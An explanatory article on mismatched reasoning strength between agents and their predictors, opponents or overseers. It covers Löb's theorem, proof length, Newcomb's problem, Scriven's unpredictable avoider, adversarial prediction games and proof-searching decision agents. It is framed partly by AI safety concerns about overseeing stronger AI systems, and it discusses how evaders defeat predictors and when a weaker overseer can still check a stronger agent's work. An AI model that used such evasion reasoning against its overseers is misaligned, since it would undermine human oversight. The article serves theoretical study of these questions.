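# Mismatched reasoning strength between an agent and its predictor, opponent or overseer

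## Formal systems, Löb's theorem and two ways of being stronger

A reasoner's strength is what it can prove or compute. An agent often has a predictor, an opponent, or an overseer who must approve its actions, and the two sides rarely reason equally well. Decision theorists, logicians, game theorists and complexity theorists have all studied such mismatches. AI safety researchers study them because people may have to supervise AI systems that reason better than they do.

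In a small example, two programs play a single round of a game in which each receives the other's source code as input and must output "cooperate" or "defect". Before the first program outputs anything, the second searches every text of up to a million symbols for a proof that the first will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls a program of this kind FairBot. The first program may run a similar search about the second, in which case each search is partly about the result of the other. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, considers such games a natural model for interactions between AI agents that can inspect one another's code.

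Now suppose one of the programs is stronger. It might search through longer candidate proofs, or it might use axioms that the other lacks. These are different advantages, and stating the difference exactly requires some logic.

### Theories, proofs and the box

A formal system, or theory, consists of axioms and rules of inference, and an algorithm can decide whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. A machine can therefore check any purported proof. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if it proves only true statements. Consistency matters because an inconsistent theory proves every statement in its language, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains.

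Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is the standard theory of the whole numbers. It has a few axioms for zero, successor (the next number), addition and multiplication, plus induction. Induction says that if zero has a property, and the successor of every number with the property also has it, then all numbers have it. There is one induction axiom for every formula, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but a machine can check whether a given formula is one of them. ZFC, the standard set theory, is far stronger and is more than enough for ordinary mathematics.

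Gödel expressed statements about proofs in arithmetic by giving every formula and every proof a code number, so that "x is a proof of y" becomes a relation between numbers that PA can verify by calculation. The sentence □φ abbreviates the arithmetical claim that some number codes a proof of φ. It is easy to confuse with PA ⊢ φ, which means that PA proves φ. Levine describes PA ⊢ φ as an assertion that we make from outside the system, and □φ as a sentence that PA can use in a proof. A subscript names the theory or the length limit, so □_ZFC φ concerns proofs in ZFC and □_k φ concerns proofs of at most k symbols.

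The sentence ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of PA, where ⊥ is some fixed absurdity such as 0 = 1. Adding this sentence to PA as an axiom gives PA+1, adding the consistency of PA+1 gives PA+2, and so on. ZFC proves all these theories consistent, so it is stronger than any of them. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* describes how anyone who accepts ZFC as sound can strengthen it in the same way, by adding its consistency as an axiom, then the consistency of the result, and continuing through the infinite ordinals.

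Not every extension of PA is an improvement. Adding □⊥, the false claim that PA is inconsistent, makes the theory unsound. The theory is still consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. It also contradicts PA+1, so neither theory is stronger than the other.

### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Gödel's second theorem states that no consistent formal system containing enough elementary arithmetic proves its own consistency. PA does not prove ¬□⊥, PA+1 does not prove that PA+1 is consistent, and the same holds for ZFC.

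Gödel used the coding to construct a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to ¬□G. If PA is consistent, PA does not prove G. This reasoning is elementary enough to formalize in PA, so PA proves ¬□⊥ → ¬□G, and therefore ¬□⊥ → G. A PA proof of ¬□⊥ would then yield a PA proof of G, which cannot exist if PA is consistent.

A proof of PA's consistency inside PA would have been poor evidence, since an inconsistent theory would also prove its own consistency. The lack of such a proof matters because David Hilbert had hoped to certify strong theories from within weak, uncontroversial ones. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that if ZFC does not prove its own consistency, no weaker theory proves ZFC consistent either. A consistency proof has to use axioms that go beyond the theory in some respect. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent using a form of induction along an ordering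 longer than that of the whole numbers.

PA never proves a sentence of the form ¬□φ, because if even one sentence has no proof in PA, then PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. This limit comes up whenever programs reason about one another. Barasz and colleagues illustrate it with a program that defects unconditionally. PA proves that the program defects, but it does not prove that PA has no proof that the program cooperates. PA+1 does prove this, because proofs of both cooperation and defection would make PA inconsistent, and PA+1 has an axiom stating that PA is consistent.

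### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about a sentence H that is provably equivalent to □H. Is H provable? Martin Löb answered in 1955, and his paper contains the general result that now bears his name:

> If a theory T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Here □ means provability in T, which must contain enough arithmetic, as PA does. Anyone who trusts PA will accept □φ → φ for every φ, since this means that what PA proves is true. Logicians call these implications reflection principles. By Löb's theorem, PA proves one of them only where it also proves φ, which makes it difficult to design a reasoner that trusts its own future proofs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, often cited this 1955 theorem. In a note introduced by MIRI's *New report* (2015), Patrick LaVictoire explained that it did so because the theorem illustrates the basic kind of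 self-reference that arises when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe.

The proof follows the pattern of Curry's paradox, an argument that seems to establish anything. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives a version about Santa Claus. Let S be the sentence "If this sentence is true, there is a Santa Claus." Suppose S is true. Then the conditional holds and its "if" part is true, so there is a Santa Claus. We have shown that if S is true, there is a Santa Claus, which is just what S says. So S is true without the assumption, and there is a Santa Claus. The paradox does not arise in arithmetic because no formula of arithmetic expresses arithmetical truth. Löb's proof replaces truth with provability.

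The formula □ has to satisfy three provability conditions, which also suffice for Gödel's second theorem:

- **P1.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. A proof is a finite object, and T can verify by calculation that its code number does code a proof of φ.
- **P2.** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ, one joins them and adds a last line, ψ.
- **P3.** T proves □φ → □□φ. This is the reasoning behind P1, carried out inside T, and it takes about a dozen pages of detail.

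The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the same conditions as D1 to D3, with the last two in the opposite order. The remaining tool is the diagonal lemma. For any property that T's language can express, the lemma gives a sentence that T proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. The equivalence guarantees only that the two sides have the same truth value, not that they mean the same thing.

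Now assume that T proves □φ → φ.

1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence S for which T proves S ↔ (□S → φ).
2. In particular T proves S → (□S → φ). By P1, T also proves □(S → (□S → φ)).
3. Two uses of P2 distribute the box, and T proves □S → (□□S → □φ).
4. By P3, T proves □S → □□S. Together with step 3 this gives □S → □φ.
5. The assumption was □φ → φ. So T proves □S → φ.
6. That is the right-hand side of the equivalence in step 1, so T proves S.
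7. By P1, T proves □S.
8. Steps 5 and 7 give φ.

The assumption enters only at step 5. Without it the derivation stops at □S → □φ, from which nothing alarming follows.

Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question, because T proves □H → H and therefore proves H. Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which φ is ⊥. A theory that proves its own consistency proves □⊥ → ⊥, and so by Löb's theorem it proves ⊥. T also proves a formalized version of Löb's theorem, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, which is the characteristic axiom of a modal logic called GL, for Gödel and Löb. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL captures all the general laws of provability in theories such as PA. Barasz and colleagues use GL to calculate what programs do against each other without writing out any arithmetic.

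### More axioms or more computation

One theory has stronger axioms than another if it proves everything the other proves and more, typically including the other's consistency. PA+1 is stronger than PA in this sense. A reasoner can also be stronger by having more computation, which means a larger proof budget, longer simulations, or access to an oracle. It can have any of these whatever its axioms are.

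Limiting proof length changes the logic as well as the amount of computation required. PA never proves ¬□φ, but whenever ¬□_k φ is true, PA proves it by checking that none of the finitely many texts within the length limit is a proof of φ. The number of texts to check grows exponentially with k. Löb's theorem also has a bounded version, which requires the proof lengths to be compatible. In September 2026, Levine listed as an open problem exactly how many symbols the shortest proof of φ can require, given a k-symbol proof of □φ → φ.

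One reasoner can have a stronger formal system while another has a larger proof budget. For example, suppose A works in PA+1 with a proof budget of 1,000,000 symbols, and B works in PA with a budget large enough to list and check every binary string of up to 1,000,000 symbols (roughly 2^1,000,001 strings).

A can prove the consistency of PA, which is one of its axioms, but by Gödel's second theorem B cannot prove it with any budget.

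B can prove some sentences that A cannot prove within its budget. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) uses one such sentence to study the lengths of proofs. By the diagonal lemma, some sentence δ is provably equivalent to "δ has no proof in PA+1 of 1,000,000 symbols or fewer". Suppose δ were false. Then PA+1 would have a short proof of δ, and it could also prove by calculation that this short proof exists, which refutes δ. So PA+1 would be inconsistent. Given that PA+1 is consistent, δ is true and A has no proof of it within budget. B proves δ by checking every string of 1,000,000 symbols or fewer and confirming that none is a PA+1 proof of δ.

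| | Consistency of PA | The sentence δ |
|---|---|---|
| A: PA+1, budget of 1,000,000 symbols | Proves it in one line | Has no proof within budget |
| B: PA, astronomically larger budget | Has no proof of any length | Proves it by exhaustive checking |

A claim that the stronger side wins or loses therefore has to specify the kind of strength. The two kinds are not independent, because adding axioms can save a great deal of search. Gödel noted in 1936 that some sentences have extremely long proofs in one theory and short proofs in a stronger one. An example is the sentence "this statement has no PA proof of fewer than a googolplex symbols." PA can prove it only with a proof of at least a googolplex symbols, whereas PA+1 needs only a short argument like the one for δ.

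Pudlák quantifies this saving. In PA, the shortest proof that PA contains no contradiction of length n has at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0. PA+1 has the general claim as an axiom, so substituting the number n gives a proof whose length is proportional to the logarithm of n. Pudlák also conjectures that if a theory T proves the consistency of S, then the length of S's shortest proof that T has no contradiction of length n grows faster than every polynomial in n. Proving this conjecture would establish P ≠ NP, so a proof is likely to be very hard to find.

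An oracle is an idealised form of computation with no resource limits. A program that lists PA's theorems will eventually reach φ if φ is among them. If φ is not, the program runs forever, and someone watching it never learns that φ is missing. Logicians call such a set semi-decidable. A halting oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly answers whether any given program ever stops, can determine whether the search for φ will succeed. A reasoner who accepts only PA can ask it whether a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC halts, and so learn whether ZFC is consistent, which ZFC itself does not prove. Stronger axioms still have an advantage in some cases. Goodstein's theorem states that certain sequences of whole numbers all eventually reach zero, although they grow enormously at first. ZFC proves it and PA does not. The oracle can settle whether any particular sequence reaches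 zero. But a program searching for an exception could not recognise one in finitely many steps, so asking whether that program halts does not settle the theorem.

### What a predictor, an opponent and an overseer need to know

How much a given advantage helps depends on the job. A predictor must always forecast the agent's choice, because the outcome depends on the forecast. Proof alone does not guarantee a forecast. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) contrast a proof verifier with a heuristic estimator. The verifier takes a statement and a purported proof and returns "true", "false" or, if the proof is invalid, a question mark. The estimator takes a statement and whatever arguments are available, and always returns a probability. A predictor that relies on proof search needs a default forecast, in effect a guess, for cases where the search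 finds no proof.

Guesses of this kind can be reasonable and still be badly wrong. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so someone who treats the primality of x and x + 1 as independent will expect about N/ln² N pairs of neighbouring primes below N. But one of any two neighbours is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. In the terms of Christiano and colleagues, the first estimate was defeasible, and nothing in its probabilities indicated that it would be revised. An agent that wants to surprise its predictor would look for structure like this that the predictor has overlooked.

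An opponent also has its own choice to make, so it needs to predict what the agent does against it in particular. The agent may need to predict the same about the opponent. If each program starts by simulating the other, neither ever finishes. Proof search avoids this regress because a proof can establish what a program outputs without running it.

Foresight matters less for an overseer than for a predictor, because the overseer judges an answer, plan or action after the agent has produced it. An overseer can usually also decline to give a verdict, which a predictor cannot, and reject anything that arrives without a convincing argument. The agent then has to find that argument. Checking a proof takes time polynomial in its length, while finding it may require a search through exponentially many texts, so an overseer with far less computation than the agent may still be able to judge its work.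 Checking does not make up for weaker axioms, however. Someone who accepts only PA and checks a ZFC proof of φ has established □_ZFC φ. To conclude φ they must also trust ZFC, and checking the proof does not justify that trust.

### Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Much of the theory uses two standard problems. The physicist William Newcomb devised the first, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. In LessWrong's *Newcomb's Problem*, the predictor is an alien called Omega, a name common in writing on AI alignment.

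| | Forecast: opaque box only | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Nozick built the example to show a conflict between two accepted principles. The principle of dominance recommends taking both boxes, since this pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. Expected utility seems to favour taking only the opaque box. If the predictor is right with probability p, one box yields p × $1,000,000 on average, and two boxes yield (1 − p) × $1,000,000 plus $1,000. One box is therefore better when p exceeds 0.5005, so the principles conflict even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Causal decision theorists reply that the calculation should use the probabilities of what the choice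 brings about. They take both boxes because the choice cannot change what the predictor has already put in the opaque box. The standard problem stipulates that the predictor is reliable but does not specify how it predicts, which leaves room to compare its reasoning strength with the agent's.

The Prisoner's Dilemma dates to an experiment in early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game with its payoffs a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the prison story to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two prisoners each choose to stay silent (cooperate) or confess (defect). In the table, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and higher numbers are better.

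| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the order of the payoffs matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone (3 here), R the reward for mutual cooperation (2), P the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (0). Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1, although both would have preferred 2. The one-shot version has no later round in which either player could reward or punish the other.

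Some theorists have resisted that conclusion. Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should manage to cooperate. One version of the argument compares them to two good students who must get the same answer to the same sum. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. The idea is controversial because similarity alone does not obviously tie one player's choice to the other's. Barasz and colleagues replace similarity with the stronger assumption that each player has some ability to predict the other, which they provide by letting programs read each other's source code.

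On that assumption, the two problems are nearly the same. If the other player's cooperation is worth $1,000,000 to you and your own defection is worth an extra $1,000, your payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are exactly those in Newcomb's table. The other program, which has read your code, plays the predictor's role.

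## Arguments and theorems about predicting someone who tries not to be predicted

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who takes only the opaque box profits when the predictor forecasts this choice correctly. A poker player or a general, by contrast, usually gains by surprising the other side. In the 1960s, philosophers argued about whether someone trying to be unpredictable could escape every possible predictor. The central question was how much calculation each side can do, and computer scientists later proved theorems about the same contest.

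### Scriven's argument

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagined a person who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about any difference between the available options. He called such a person "a contrapredictive". Later authors write about avoiders and evaders.

Suppose the avoider knows all the information the predictor uses and can work out its consequences before choosing. Suppose also that this information is true and implies that the avoider will choose A. The avoider can derive the same conclusion and will then choose B. So the information implied something false, which true information cannot do. Scriven concluded that the predictor's information either contains an error or implies no forecast.

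Social scientists already knew that publishing a forecast can make it wrong, as when an election poll changes how people vote. A forecaster can avoid that problem by keeping the forecast secret, but secrecy doesn't help against Scriven's avoider, who works out the forecast without hearing it. Scriven observed that a programmer could easily give a computer the same motive as a human avoider, and inferred that even a deterministic world need not be predictable.

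Scriven allowed that the avoider may be mistaken about what the predictor knows. The avoider may then reconstruct the wrong forecast, and the real one may come true. A predictor with secret information should therefore hold it back until a great deal is at stake, since acting on it is likely to reveal it.

### The Compatibility Premise

*Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (Lewis and Richardson, 1966) defends Scriven against the common response that the predictor should work out a forecast and then reverse it. However many times the predictor reverses the forecast, the avoider duplicates the final version and acts against it. The paper's own objection to Scriven's argument concerns the amount of calculation involved.

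If a prediction fails because the predictor runs out of time, that does not show that anyone is unpredictable in principle. Scriven's argument therefore needs a predictor who can finish calculating the forecast and an avoider who can finish duplicating that calculation. But to forecast what the avoider will do, the predictor has to work out the avoider's calculations, and the avoider has to reproduce the predictor's. How much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Scriven assumed that some pair of amounts lets both finish, which Lewis and Richardson call the Compatibility Premise.

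A small example shows how the premise can fail. Suppose the predictor can calculate for p steps and the avoider for a steps, and each needs at least one more step than the other has. The predictor finishes only if p ≥ a + 1, and the avoider only if a ≥ p + 1, so they cannot both finish.

| Predictor's steps | Avoider's steps | Who finishes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 100 | Predictor only | The forecast is correct |
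| 101 | 102 | Avoider only | The predictor has to guess, and the avoider does the opposite |
| 103 | 102 | Predictor only | The forecast is correct |
| 100 | 100 | Neither | One guess against another |

Both can finish only if p is at least a + 1 and a + 1 is at least p + 2. Then p would have to be at least p + 2, which is impossible, so no pair of amounts lets both finish.

Other requirements would be compatible. If each side needed only 10 steps plus half as many as the other had, 20 steps each would be enough. Lewis and Richardson compare the question to an arms race, in which there may or may not be armament levels that satisfy both countries.

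They found no reason to accept the premise, and considered it a good reason to reject the premise that it leads to Scriven's conclusion. There is also a direct argument for their view, which doesn't assume that Scriven's conclusion is false. Suppose that a predictor's method never gives a wrong forecast when it finishes. An avoider who finished duplicating the method would do the opposite of what it forecast and make the forecast wrong. So such a predictor and the avoider can never both finish.

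It is easy to accept the premise by accident, because the claim that "both can do enough calculation" is ambiguous. Three statements need to be kept apart:

- For every avoider, some possible predictor can forecast what that avoider does.
- For every predictor, some possible avoider can escape that predictor.
- Some possible avoider can escape every predictor.

In the example, an avoider with 100 steps loses to a predictor with 101, who loses to an avoider with 102, and so on. The first two statements are true and the third is false, just as every whole number has a larger one but no whole number is the largest. Lewis and Richardson accept that Scriven's reasoning establishes the second statement, apart from lucky guesses, but they think Scriven clearly wanted the third. Scriven's own comparison with Gödel supports only the second, since PA+1 fills a gap in PA but has a gap of its own. Scriven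 likewise wrote that more knowledge makes new predictions possible but also creates new impossible ones.

Scriven could instead posit an avoider with no limit, who postpones the choice until the duplicate calculation is finished or it is clear that the predictor cannot finish. Lewis and Richardson concede that nobody could predict this avoider, but they deny that such an avoider is possible. They argue that if an avoider can be unlimited, so can a predictor. Neither would stop before finishing, so if one finished, the other eventually could too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, both must calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson allow an avoider any finite limit, however high, but they do not grant that anyone could calculate endlessly, even in principle.

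### Legg's theorem and Hibbard's game

Forty years later, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg proved exact counterparts of the two true statements. Legg's predictor is a program that takes any finite string of 0s and 1s and always returns a guess at the next symbol. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses.

No computable predictor learns every computable sequence, although each computable sequence has a predictor that learns it, namely one that contains the program generating the sequence. For any computable predictor, we can construct a computable sequence that it always predicts wrongly by making each symbol the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the previous symbols.

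The program that generates this sequence is only a fixed amount longer than the predictor, because it only adds an instruction to flip each guess. So a predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of up to n bits must be at least roughly n bits long, even if it has unlimited time. Strength here means program length, but Legg notes that the argument also applies to running time because flipping a bit takes almost no time.

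Legg's sequences are fixed in advance, whereas in Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008) both sides react to each other. In each round, a predictor and an evader output a 0 or a 1 at the same time. The predictor wins if the outputs match, and the evader wins if they differ. Both are programs that always return an answer, and each works from the full list of the other's earlier outputs. The predictor "learns to predict" the evader if the predictor wins every round from some point on, and the evader "learns to evade" if the evader does.

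Let f be any computable increasing function, which sets a time limit for each round. Hibbard's Proposition 1 is that some predictor learns to predict every evader that eventually stays within the limit, and some evader learns to evade every predictor that does. The predictor works as follows. Before round n + 1, it

1. lists every evader program of at most n bits,
2. runs each of them on the actual history of the game, up to the time limit,
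3. discards those whose outputs differ from what the evader has done so far, and
4. predicts the next output of the first remaining program in a fixed order, or 1 if none remains.

Once n is large enough, the real evader's program is on the list, and step 3 never removes it. Only finitely many programs come before it in the order. Each of these can cause at most one more wrong prediction, because a wrong prediction is a mismatch that permanently eliminates the program. So after finitely many mistakes, the predictor is right in every round. The winning evader uses the same construction with the roles exchanged. It simulates all the predictors and outputs the opposite of the forecast it expects.

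Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, later corrected a small error in the definitions. An evader's running time can depend on the predictions it receives, so the limit has to cover the slowest case among all possible histories. They also use the game to measure predictors' strength, counting a predictor as stronger if it learns to predict evaders whose running times grow faster. No algorithm can compute Hibbard's original version of this measure, or even determine in every case which of two predictors scores higher.

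Hibbard interprets Proposition 1 as describing an arms race in computing resources, but the proposition applies only when one side has an enormous lead. To predict round 401, the predictor has to run about 2^401 programs, or 5 × 10^120. Hibbard cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed no more than 10^120 elementary operations in its history. Neither guarantee applies when the winning predictor plays the winning evader built for the same limit f, because both need more time than f allows. As in the example with steps, a slower and more thorough opponent can beat whichever side we fix first.

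To test whether smaller advantages also matter, Hibbard simulated players that used lookup tables to learn each other's behaviour. Such players are a simple relative of the finite automata that game theorists study in repeated games. The size of a player's table represented its computing resources. Both players usually started with tables of equal size, and a player's table grew when it won a round and shrank when it lost. Over a broad range of settings, one player eventually acquired all the resources and kept them.

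The result has limited generality because the rules turned every win into more resources. The experiments show that an early lead tends to compound under such rules, but not how often a player with twice the resources would win if both players' resources stayed fixed. Hibbard thought that markets, war and politics have a similar feedback, and for this reason expected AI to concentrate power in a small group of people.

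### When a player may run forever

In *The IMP game*, Brand and Dowe (2016) study Iterated Matching Pennies (IMP), a close relative of Hibbard's game, which they trace back to Scriven. A pursuer tries to match an evader's bit in each round, and both see only which earlier rounds were matches. A player's payoff is the share of rounds it wins in the long run.

In the first version of the game, programs must always halt. Each player picks a program, possibly at random, once before the game starts. Because all programs can be put in a single infinite list, some finite set of them must have nearly all the probability, say 99%. An opponent designed for this distribution can store that set, assume it faces the first program, and move to the next whenever it loses a round. With 99% probability, it wins all but finitely many rounds. Pursuer and evader can both use this method, so the advantage lies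 with whichever side can tailor its program to the other's strategy. The game has no Nash equilibrium, since for any pair of strategies, at least one player would gain by switching.

Brand and Dowe then allow programs that may never halt, and count a missing answer as a 0. With this change, the pursuer has a strategy that loses only finitely many rounds against any evader. The pursuer keeps a count d of its losses, runs program number d from a list of all programs, and returns that program's answer. If it keeps losing, it eventually reaches the evader's own program and matches it from then on. This holds even in rounds where the evader's program runs forever, because the pursuer's copy does too and both missing answers count as 0.

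Flipping the pursuer's answer does not work for the evader, because the pursuer may never answer. The evader would then have to output 1 to differ from it, but no program can detect in general that an answer will never come. The pursuer therefore wins with no more computing power than the evader, even if both receive the same oracle. Hibbard's players must answer in every round, so neither can exploit a missing answer and the game remains symmetric.

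### Revealed forecasts and the halting problem

Philosophers now call Scriven's puzzle the paradox of predictability, and they often discuss a version in which the predictor must reveal its forecast. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that flashes red if it is fed the prediction "green" and green if it is fed "red". Anyone could build such a box in a deterministic world, yet even a predictor with complete knowledge of the past and unlimited computing power could not give it a correct prediction. This is the clearest case of a much stronger reasoner losing to a much weaker opponent, and the predictor loses only because the box acts after receiving the forecast.

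Explanations of the paradox differ. Stefaan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers argued in 2010 that it arises only if the predictor is part of the physical universe, the forecast reaches the system being predicted, and the system acts against the forecast. An observer outside the universe would reveal nothing to the system and could predict everything. Ismael instead attributes the paradox to limits on the information that a predictor inside the universe can have. However many past events the predictor knows about, those events fix the future only if nothing else exists that could interfere, and the predictor can never be in a position to know that nothing else does.

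Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* sets out in detail Victor Gijsbers's explanation, which relies on Alan Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem. Suppose a test program could tell whether any given program halts. We could then write a second program that applies this test to itself and does the opposite, halting only if the test finds that it will run forever. The test would be wrong about the second program, so no such test exists. If we replace "halts" with "outputs 1", the second program becomes Scriven's avoider.

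Gijsbers argues that it makes no difference whether the predictor is inside the universe. An outside observer also has to reach the forecast by some procedure, and if the avoider can carry out the same procedure, the observer fails too. Complete information does not help either, which suggests that Ismael's explanation is incomplete. Brand and Dowe point out that Lewis and Richardson's reply already depended on the halting problem, although it never mentioned Turing machines.

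Rummens answered in 2024 that this is a formal construction with no bearing on physical agents. Takács sides with Gijsbers, but goes too far in concluding that no deterministic system can ever be predicted. Turing's theorem rules out a single program that is right about all programs, but many programs can still be predicted, such as one that always outputs 0.

Gijsbers's diagnosis seems right for Scriven's original case, in which the avoider has to duplicate the predictor's calculation. It fits Ismael's box less well, because the box calculates nothing and would defeat a predictor with a halting oracle as easily as any other. If that predictor kept its forecasts secret, it could predict every ordinary program, because an ordinary program cannot reproduce the oracle's answers.

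### Random moves

When interests are opposed and forecasts stay secret, the side with a large enough lead in computation wins, unless the other side can randomise. Hibbard notes that a player who makes truly random choices, with 0 and 1 equally likely, wins half the rounds on average whatever the opponent does. In the lookup-table experiments, making random moves more frequent stopped either player from keeping all the resources. A weak predictor can likewise toss a coin and be right half the time against any evader. By Legg's argument, it cannot count on doing better, because a strong enough evader can estimate the predictor's probabilities and choose the symbol the predictor is less likely to guess.

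The randomness has to be genuine and generated during the game. A pseudo-random generator is an ordinary program, so an opponent with enough computation can learn to predict it. In the IMP game, an evader who picks a program at random before the first round still loses almost every round to the pursuer, because the program itself is deterministic.

Lewis and Richardson did not think that randomising saved Scriven's thesis, because it makes an avoider only as unpredictable as, for example, a quantum event. Randomising also works less well than successfully duplicating the predictor's forecast. With n options, a random choice matches the forecast one time in n, while an avoider who duplicates the forecast can always choose something else. Scriven calculated the difference as u/n, where u is the value of surprising the predictor. Superior computation is therefore worth u/2 to an avoider with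 two options, but only u/10 to one with ten.

An avoider who cannot out-calculate the predictor can gain by adding options. In Scriven's example, the Soviets attack either New York or Los Angeles, and American missile defences have a 75% chance of coping if they are all at the right city. The defenders have to guess the city, so their chance of success is 37.5%. If the attacker adds three more cities to the list, that chance falls to 15%.

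## Proofs about Newcomb's problem when agent and predictor differ in strength

Scriven's avoider gains by calculating more than the predictor can. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the agent wants the predictor to succeed, and the computer scientist Gary Drescher described a version in which extra calculation costs the agent $999,000.

Drescher's agent follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Roughly, a UDT agent asks what would happen if its program produced each possible output, and picks the output with the best consequences. In the standard problem it takes only the opaque box, because the predictor's forecast depends on the same program. But Drescher's predictor has too little computing power to simulate the agent, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent decides and how much the agent can compute. The agent can simulate the predictor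 in full.

The agent runs the simulation and learns the forecast. It then assigns that forecast probability 1 whichever choice it considers, so taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. The predictor can follow this reasoning without simulating anything. It forecasts that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. A much simpler program that always takes only the opaque box would have been easy to predict and received $1,000,000.

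The problem is known as "agent simulates predictor". Vladimir Slepnev modeled it formally in *Example decision theory problem* (2011), giving the predictor stronger axioms to make up for its lack of computation. In the comments on his post *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012), he explained that with these axioms, some statements have short proofs in the predictor's theory but only long ones in the agent's. The extreme example is the consistency of the agent's theory, which only the predictor can prove.

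### An agent that searches for proofs

Proving anything about this contest requires an exact procedure for determining "what would follow". Slepnev proposed one in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). The agent is a program A that outputs 1 (take the opaque box only) or 2 (take both). The problem, including the predictor and the boxes, is a program U that contains A and outputs the payoff. A has the source code of both programs and searches for proofs of sentences of the form A() = a → U() = u, meaning that if A outputs a, the payoff is u.

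These sentences can mislead the agent, because an if-then sentence with a false "if" part is true whatever its "then" part is. *A model of UDT without proof limits* illustrates this with a program U that returns 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2. Suppose the agent first finds a proof that U returns 0 for action 2. It compares 5 with 0 and outputs 1. That makes "A() = 2" false, so the sentence about action 2 is true. The agent gets 5 instead of 10 even if its theory is sound. Decision theorists call such proofs spurious.

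Patrick LaVictoire's version of the agent guards against them by starting with the highest payoff:

1. Search for a proof that one of the actions leads to $1,001,000.
2. Search for a proof that one of them leads to $1,000,000.
3. Do the same for $1,000.
4. Do the same for $0.

The agent takes the action named in the first proof it finds, or takes both boxes if all four searches fail. Acting on a proof makes the "if" part of the proved sentence true, so if the theory is sound, the agent gets the payoff in the "then" part.

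### LaVictoire's lemma

LaVictoire considered two reasoners with opposite advantages. One searches all ZFC proofs of up to N symbols. The other has only PA, but searches PA proofs of every length and can tell when no proof exists, which takes a halting oracle. A lemma connects them:

> Suppose ZFC has a short proof that the program A outputs 1 or 2 within a stated number of steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof of A() = 1 ↔ □_PA[A() = 1].

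"Short" here means about log N symbols, roughly as many as it takes to write the number N. The two directions of the equivalence have different justifications.

- **From right to left.** ZFC proves that PA is sound. So if PA proves that A outputs 1, A does output 1.
- **From left to right.** If A outputs 1, PA can prove this by writing out the whole computation. ZFC does not have to write it out. It only has to prove that such a PA proof exists.

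A program that checks every ZFC proof of up to N symbols runs for a number of steps exponential in N. The lemma still holds, because writing "2^N" takes hardly more symbols than writing "N". But the PA proof is longer than the computation itself, because it has to record the contents of the machine's memory at each step. If the PA reasoner had a limit on proof length, that limit would have to be much larger than N.

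### Case 1: the agent has ZFC

The predictor, Omega, searches PA proofs without limit until it finds a proof that the agent takes one box or a proof that the agent takes both. It fills the opaque box if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent searches ZFC proofs of up to N symbols, where N is large.

1. The agent's search is finite, so the lemma applies to the agent. ZFC has a short proof of A() = 1 ↔ □_PA[A() = 1].
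2. The right-hand side is Omega's condition for filling the box. (PA cannot also prove that the agent takes both boxes, because PA is sound, which ZFC proves.) So ZFC proves that the box is full exactly when the agent takes it alone.
3. It follows in ZFC that one box pays $1,000,000 and two boxes pay $1,000.
4. The agent's first search is for $1,001,000. Suppose it found a proof that some action pays this much. The agent would take the action, and ZFC could prove that it does by following the computation. ZFC would then prove that the payoff is $1,001,000 and, by step 3, that it is something else. Since ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no such proof.
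5. The second search is for $1,000,000. By the same reasoning, the agent finds no proof that two boxes pay this. It does find the proof from step 3 that one box does, and takes one box.
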